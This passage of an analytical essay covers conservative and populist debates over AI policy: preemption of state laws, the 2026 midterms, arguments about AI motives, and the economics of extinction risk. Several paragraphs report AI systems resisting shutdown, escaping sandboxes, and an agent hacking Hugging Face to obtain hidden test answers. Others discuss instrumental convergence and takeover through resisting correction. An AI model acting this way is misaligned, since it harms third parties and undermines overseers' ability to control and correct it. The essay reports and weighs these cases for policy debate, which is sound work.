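The populist right worries about jobs, children, corporate power, human dignity and loss of control over AI, though its members rank these concerns differently. In January 2026, *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) quoted Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, on young people losing entry-level work to AI. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wanted policy to protect children and family life. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation traced the dispute to whether people are purely material beings or have souls.

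AI safety advocates most directly share the fear of losing control of AI. Three of the five witnesses at Hawley's September hearing came from groups that work on this danger: the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of rapid AI progress. Many advocates also fear that AI will concentrate power, and some have joined the campaign to protect children. In Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that favors caution, divides the skeptics' concerns into immediate harms and long-term or existential threats. Hawley gives the immediate harms more weight. He wrote in June that AI's most dangerous frontier was "your child's bedroom".

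Solving the control problem would strain the alliance. An AI that reliably obeyed its owners would remove the safety advocates' main fear, but it could still replace truckers and would make its owners more powerful. It would not satisfy the religious objectors either. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's *War Room* podcast, told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was among the most blasphemous things a person could do, an objection that applies even if the AI is safe.

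Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, comes closer to the safety advocates by relying on what AI companies report about their own products. His Washington Examiner article *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026) cites a Palisade Research test in which OpenAI's o3 model did not shut down when told to. It also cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos model escaped a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and posted details of the escape on public websites without being asked. Thayer says Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 25 percent. Amodei's 2025 statement was weaker. He gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

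Thayer's use of company evidence makes it hard to dismiss him as an opponent of technology. But he argues against a libertarian policy of doing nothing, which is not quite what AEI's writers propose, since they rely on courts and existing law. His remedies are modest for someone who takes extinction seriously. He asks for targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, and says they need not stifle innovation. Even Ball, who doubts that AI will cause extinction, supports mandatory audits.

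### Pethokoukis's reply

Pethokoukis answered the conference speech the next day in *Luddite's lament* (2025), calling it "thoroughly Down Wing". He recalls a 2019 op-ed in which Hawley contrasted the Moon landing with the shallowness of smartphones and social media, and urged Americans to hope again for medical cures, better transport and space travel. Since then, Pethokoukis writes, American technology companies have restored the country's ability to reach space, developed a pandemic vaccine and released AI models that may help with everything on Hawley's list.

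Hawley asked for grand innovation, yet his speech gave almost no weight to the cures AI might bring. But the comparison does not rebut his argument about power, because a person can want the cures and still object to a few companies owning the AI that finds them. The Moon landing was also a government project with a public purpose, so Hawley's admiration for it is fairly consistent with his wish for elected officials to direct AI.

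Pethokoukis has given a more direct answer on work. In *AI and Jobs* (October 2026), he forecasts disruption, but within the kind of "dynamic, churning labor market" that workers already know. Hawley had already conceded in his June op-ed that new jobs may appear, but objected that displaced workers cannot easily follow investment into another industry or region. The two disagree about who bears the burden of the transition and how much help those people are owed. Pethokoukis's forecast also depends on the pace of change. In February he had raised the prospect of automating most office tasks within 18 months, and churn on that scale would be unfamiliar to workers.

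### The fight over state laws

Hawley's side won its clearest victory in the fight over preemption. Thierer first proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to the R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*. In May 2025 the House passed a version of it inside Trump's budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The moratorium would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that singled out AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) stressed that general laws on fraud, discrimination and privacy would still have applied. They compared the plan with actions Congress took in the 1990s to block some state rules on telecommunications and internet taxes without replacing them.

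In their 2023 essay, Thierer and AEI's Orrell also favored relying on general law. The essay predates the moratorium, however, so it does not show that Orrell supported the moratorium.

The exception for general laws did not satisfy conservatives worried about children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the moratorium would undo a child protection law her legislature had just passed, and that the legislature would not meet again for two years. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the provision. Senators Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson broke with their party over it. Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with some exemptions, but the deal collapsed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. The Senate then voted 99–1 for an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the moratorium.

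The vote exaggerates the agreement, because by then senators could see that the moratorium had lost. Thierer blamed the defeat on Republican hostility toward Big Tech. That was clearly part of the reason, but the governors and Paxton also had an obvious interest in keeping their powers.

Mitchell reports that on December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told two advisers to recommend a federal law that would override them. Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected. The White House sent Congress a legislative framework the following March, but Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* found Republicans still divided over children's safety, copyright and data centers. By June, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* (2026), DeSantis was calling preemption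 "bad policy" and "even worse politics".

That same month Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. In return, the largest frontier developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo audits twice a year by licensed private firms. This is close to Thierer's division of labor between Congress and the states, with Ball's auditors added. The draft answers the main objection to the 2025 moratorium, that it offered no federal rules in exchange. But a company could still release a model after a bad audit. The draft also has no clause making the ban on state laws depend on the federal duties, so a court could strike down the duties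 and leave the ban in place.

Unions and civil liberties groups opposed the draft's preemption. Howell's doubts about regulating unknown harms would count equally against the draft's audits and the state laws it would suspend, so her general argument does not show which she would prefer. Solender reports that by September, Obernolte and Trahan were promoting a comprehensive bill called the Frontier Act.

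### AI in the November midterms

Populists often say that conservative voters agree with them. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for safeguards, told Woolf that about 70 percent of both Republicans and Democrats were not excited about AI, though people can be unexcited about AI without supporting any particular law. Tim Estes, who sells AI safety products for children, told Mitchell that the factions opposed to rapid AI development made up at least 80 percent of Trump's base, but he cited no poll.

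In September 2026 Pethokoukis forecast that affordability, not AI, would be the big issue in the midterms. The national polls mostly support his forecast. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) surveyed 3,000 midterm voters for the progressive pollster Navigator and report in *The Receipts* that 60 percent put inflation and the cost of living among their top five issues. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the Republican pollster Cygnal found AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent.

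Opponents of data center development, however, won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters ranked data centers among their top issues. That result is compatible with Cygnal's 1 percent, because a voter can count data centers among several top issues and still vote mainly on something else.

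The results for individual candidates are harder to interpret. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favorable to AI. But Republicans in Congress generally favor data centers, and the party had a terrible year, so many of the losers would have had such records anyway. Newsweek also counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio among the defeated boosters, although he had sponsored a bill to make technology companies pay for the power their data centers use.

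Affordability and AI overlapped as issues in this election, since many people objected to data centers because they feared higher electricity bills. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat a Republican senator with ads accusing her opponent of caring more about a data center than about living costs. Pethokoukis was right about the top issue, but by treating AI as a separate subject he missed that many voters saw it as a cost-of-living issue. The results fit Hawley's argument about who pays for AI better than his argument about transhumanism, and they are not evidence that voters fear extinction.

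Hawley responded to the Republican losses by calling for a national moratorium on data centers. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) places him near Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had already proposed a moratorium. A halt in construction would slow the growth of computing power, which some supporters of pacing also want to limit. It would also reduce the United States' lead in computing power, which by Parrack's calculation gives the country room to slow its research without falling behind China. Keeping American chips and AI technology from China, as Hawley wants to do, would offset some of that loss.

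In *The AI Backlash Will Hurt the People Politicians Want to Help*, AEI's Jamison and Haak (2026) point out that candidates who now restrict data centers once celebrated the jobs and tax revenue they bring. This is a strong argument against a moratorium, since a town that blocks a data center gives up both. It is a much weaker argument against Hawley's GRID Act, which would let companies keep building if they supplied their own power.

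## What AI safety advocates object to, and what the evidence shows

The main objections to AEI's case come from writers who were not replying to its scholars. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, answers Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, weigh faster growth against the risk of extinction. These objections apply to AEI only where its scholars make the same argument. Pethokoukis, however, has replied directly to both the AI Futures Project and the two economists.

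### Whether AI needs a motive to do harm

Harper holds that an AI let loose on the world would have no reason or impulse to hurt anyone. In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, Pethokoukis (2025) similarly criticizes safety researchers for treating AI as if it had an instinct for self-preservation. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

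AI safety advocates reply that the danger comes from ordinary goals people assign. Suppose a company tells a capable system to produce as much of something as it can. The system cannot do this if someone switches it off, and it will produce more with more electricity and computing power. It could therefore work out that it should keep running and gather resources, though nobody asked it to do either. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Growiec and Prettner argue that a conflict between an AI's objectives and people's, for example over energy, would be enough for an AI takeover.

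Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, made the same argument to a reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026). He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals would realize it had to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. His example of a chatbot that seemed to want to live was weaker than his argument, because the chatbot had been instructed to pursue its goal at all costs and told that nothing else mattered.

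The best reply comes from the philosopher Maarten Boudry. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress, calls the argument "too clever by half" and says it relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". The goals of living things all trace back to genes that had to reach the next generation, and AI has no such history. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich also dispute the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's claim that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. This reply works well against Hendrycks but less well against Hinton, whose argument needs only a goal and the ability to plan. It is still unclear whether trained models hold goals firmly enough, and for long enough, to plan in this way.

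An incident in July 2026 bears on Harper's premise. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit known software flaws, and had loosened their usual safeguards to see their full abilities. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the agent escaped a test environment OpenAI had meant to isolate, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the hidden answers to the test. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, differed over whether the agent had gone rogue, but neither described malice. Woodward said it hadn't, because it was asked to do something and did it by cheating. Hobbhahn thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended.

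The disclosed damage was small, consisting of several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. But the agent harmed another company without any impulse to do so, because the break-in was useful for its task. Harper could correctly reply that this is far from killing people, but that argument would rely on the limits of what such agents can do, not on their lack of a motive.

Cheating on a test also does not prove that catastrophe is likely. An agent that cheats is taking a shortcut to a result someone asked for. To cause a catastrophe, it would also have to continue acting harmfully while people tried to stop it, and be able to defeat them.

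Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that researchers had run tests like OpenAI's for years, but that models had now become capable enough for a failed test to reach real systems. If limited ability is the main protection against catastrophe, that protection will weaken as models improve, so the speed of progress matters a great deal.

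### Whether superintelligence is close

Pethokoukis accepts that superintelligence could come "sooner rather than later", but thinks the economics in AI 2040, a leading forecast, are absurd. AI 2040 is a sequel to the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario AI 2027, and its preferred plan is for the United States and China to agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Pethokoukis writes in *FP! Week In Review #41* that under this plan, real GDP grows by 50 percent in 2032 and by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent.

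An economy growing 100 percent a year would multiply its output 32 times in five years. Pethokoukis thinks the public would never allow such growth, and notes that Rhode Island had just regulated self-checkout machines to protect jobs. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) adapts the legal maxim that a jury may disregard all the testimony of a witness who lies about one important fact. He argues that if one key premise of a scenario is absurd, readers can reasonably treat the whole scenario as absurd.

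The maxim does not apply well to forecasts. A lie casts doubt on a witness's honesty, and so on everything else the witness says, but a bad growth forecast is much weaker evidence about how fast AI research will go. Pethokoukis himself takes the technical side of AI 2040 seriously. Superintelligence could also be dangerous before it transforms the economy.

Growiec and Prettner, two economists who are themselves alarmed about extinction, lend support to his doubts about growth. They simulate growth of only 5 to 40 percent a year, because they expect it to follow the accumulation of computing hardware. They also argue that explosive growth would require an AI takeover, since slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If they are right, AI 2040's "controlled explosive growth" is impossible, because people could not have explosive growth and stay in control.

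In 2025, writers at the AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. They argued that the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads. Hospitals were slow to adopt specialized AI tools, for instance, but one study they cite found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The users who matter most in their scenario are AI companies, the government and the military, and a state law about checkouts would not slow any of them down. The writers concede that factories and robots face more obstacles, and it is hard to see how GDP could double every year without a great many of both.

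Published forecasts of when AI will outperform people at every economically valuable task differ by up to two decades. Growiec and Prettner list dates from 2027, in the AI Futures Project's first scenario, to 2047, from a survey of AI researchers. The median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus was 2032 as of April 2026. Most of these dates fit Pethokoukis's "sooner rather than later", but the range is too wide to show that the AI Futures Project is right about the pace.

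Salib (2026) takes catastrophic risk seriously but doubts the self-improvement loop. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib argues that an improved AI would threaten the original as superhuman AI threatens people, so most systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. The argument uses instrumental convergence, which usually supports predictions of doom, to dispute one of them. But a company could still use its models to build better ones unless the models refused or sabotaged the work, and Salib grants that people could create dangerous superintelligence without help from AI.

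Much of this dispute goes away once forecasts of what AI can do are separated from forecasts of its economic effects. Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, drew this distinction in an interview with Pethokoukis, saying that the frontier is moving extremely fast but companies will take a while to reorganize around it. Pethokoukis (2026), in *How fast is transformative AI approaching*, similarly contrasts San Francisco optimists, who expect a sudden break, with East Coast skeptics, who see the early days of a buildout. Both camps have little evidence for their economic forecasts. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody is estimating how long a superintelligence would take to develop particular technologies, or what resources it would need.

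Pethokoukis has a better argument against AI 2040's treaty than against its timeline. In *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026), he doubts that governments will do much to delay AI, citing political polarization, competition with China and the Trump administration's inability to carry out a major governance effort. But he titled the column he was summarizing "Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown".

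### What precaution costs

AEI's Will Rinehart argues that rules on AI models impose a heavy paperwork burden and fail to address the real source of danger. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) criticized New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of frontier models to write and publish safety plans. He asked leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

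Rinehart describes the first-year burden as effectively one full-time employee. He did not convert that to dollars, but in a related study, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (2025), he quotes a wage of $100.61 an hour for lawyers, from California's official assessment of new privacy rules. At that rate, the first year would cost about $108,000 to $283,000. The bill covered models that cost $100 million or more to train, so compliance would add 0.1 to 0.3 percent to the training cost of the cheapest of them. Even at $395 an hour, the market rate he quotes for contract software engineers, the highest estimate would be about $1.1 million.

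These numbers leave out what may be the larger costs, including fees for outside auditors. A developer unsure whether a court would find its model "unreasonably" risky might delay a release, and Ball has explained how expensive each week of delay can be. Rinehart put the possible fines at $5 million to $15 million, many times the cost of the paperwork. The estimate is therefore closer to a minimum than a total. But it is poor evidence of a heavy burden on companies that spend nine figures on a single model, and supporters of the bill could cite it in their favor.

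The method is also shaky. In the earlier study, which Rinehart also posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety advocates, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours a company would spend on a proposed federal reporting rule. The official estimate implied 333 hours per company. ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concluded that officials may be too optimistic, but he had no record of the hours companies actually worked, so he could not tell which estimate was closest. He admits that all such estimates are "heroic".

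Rinehart also makes an argument that does not depend on this arithmetic. The bill was meant to reduce the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and he replies that the real risk lies in access to the materials needed to make them. He adds that training a model to behave well prevents accidents better than it stops malicious users, and that companies increasingly rely on filters and monitoring outside the model. Controls on materials are a good idea, and Ball similarly calls for stronger biosecurity. But they would not stop a cyberattack such as the Hugging Face break-in, which required no such materials. The bill also let developers choose their own safeguards, so a safety plan built around filters and monitoring could have satisfied it.

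Frazier complained that the RAISE Act's penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, that some of its terms were vague, and that the state attorney general lacked resources. Ball and Rozenshtein had said much the same about SB 1047, an earlier California bill. Salib replies that such points "tip easily into fully general objections", because every law has vague terms and every regulator has limited resources. In his view, critics who want federal rules instead must describe a better law and show that Congress is likely to pass it.

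Salib's reply applies to part of Rinehart's case. Rinehart asks, for example, why a company with working safety protocols should have to keep records for five years, but one could ask the same kind of question about most safety laws. The reply does not address his point about materials, because that point is specific to weapons. It applies best to Howell's general doubt about regulating unknown harms.

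Salib expected no federal action on AI safety anytime soon, and he has been only partly right. President Trump signed an order on reviewing new models a year later, but a comprehensive bill was still a proposal in September 2026.

New York later enacted the RAISE Act, one of the three state laws that Ball would turn into a federal law. Rinehart wrote while the bill was still in committee. Salib wrote after the Assembly had passed it and gave higher penalties, of $10 million to $30 million. Rinehart's hours may therefore apply to a draft that differs from the final law. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, had said that most AI companies would not have to change much of what they were already doing. If he was right, compliance is inexpensive, but the law adds little protection except against a company that would otherwise abandon its plan.

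### How much risk growth is worth

Pethokoukis argues that fast growth is worth some risk, and that fear of extinction should not be allowed to dominate every decision about AI. Growiec and Prettner tried to calculate how much risk would be acceptable. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people can. Extinction, or a permanent loss of human power, can come about in two ways. An AI that has taken over may have the wrong goals from the start, or it may begin with good goals and resist correction when they turn out to be flawed. In symbols:

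p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong, and p₄ the chance that an AI with good goals resists later correction. If each is one half, the total risk is about 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner ask what risk a benevolent planner would accept rather than predict the true figure.

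In the simplest version, the planner compares two futures. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. With one, consumption grows much faster, but there is a chance p₃ that everyone dies immediately. The planner adds up the value people get from consumption in all future years, giving later years less weight. This total is W₀ without a takeover and W₁ with a safe one. The planner is indifferent when (1 − p₃)W₁ = W₀, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − W₀/W₁.

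The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1 or less, well-being can rise without limit, and a vastly richer world may justify a large gamble. Above 1, well-being has a ceiling, and people who already live comfortably are close to it. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the results are:

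| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.28 percent |
| 2 | 0.001 percent |

The economists prefer values above 1, in line with most empirical estimates. (Their text gives 0.0028 percent for the third case, but their calculations show 0.0028 as a proportion, which is 0.28 percent.) At 1.5, raising growth from 5 to 40 percent a year raises the acceptable risk only from 0.11 to 0.30 percent. This weakens any defense of fast development that rests mainly on growth. Franzen reports Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, which is far above the limit at 1.5 and well below the limit at 1, so two people who accept that estimate could still disagree about whether to go ahead.

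Pethokoukis read the first version of the paper in March 2025 as a sign that some people worried about AI would like to end its development: "Full stop. Shut it down." He had some grounds, since that version said a planner with realistic risk aversion would probably avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. The milder April 2026 version says the planner "may even prefer to refrain" if the risk cannot fall to zero. But both statements concern transformative AI and do not argue for stopping the medical tools and office software that exist now. The 2026 version's main recommendation is to spend much more on safety research. Pethokoukis's reading is a fair account of what the model implies about transformative AI, but he is wrong about what the economists want done about AI in general.

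His criticisms of the model are better than his summary of it. He says its conclusions depend on assumptions nobody can prove, and both the table and another of the model's results support this. With risk aversion of 1.5 and the same growth and discount rates, the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because a 3 percent discount rate gives the distant future almost no weight. Few AI safety advocates would accept that. Growiec and Prettner ask readers to treat the results "with due caution", because their model applies a measure of how people spread consumption over time to the survival of the species.

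Pethokoukis also objects that the paper neglects other threats, such as pandemics and nuclear war, which advanced AI might help prevent. The paper cites estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that imply a nearly 7 percent chance that something other than AI causes extinction by 2100, or a little under 0.1 percent a year. If AI removed all of that danger at once, a planner with the same discount rate could accept an extinction risk from AI of very roughly 2 or 3 percent, about ten times the limit in the table. Even with that generous assumption, the result is well short of Hubinger's 10 percent. The basic comparison also counts only consumption, so it leaves out the longer lives that Orrell, Thierer and Meserole hoped AI would bring.

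Pethokoukis and the economists agree more than his opening suggests. He thinks the most pragmatic use of the paper is to support "some" more spending on safety research, and that a federally funded moonshot might be warranted. He also reports a calculation by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that governments should spend at least 1 percent of economic output a year on AI safety. Pethokoukis does not commit himself to a figure or say what should happen if the money is spent and the risk stays high. In that case, the economists' planner might choose not to build transformative AI at all.
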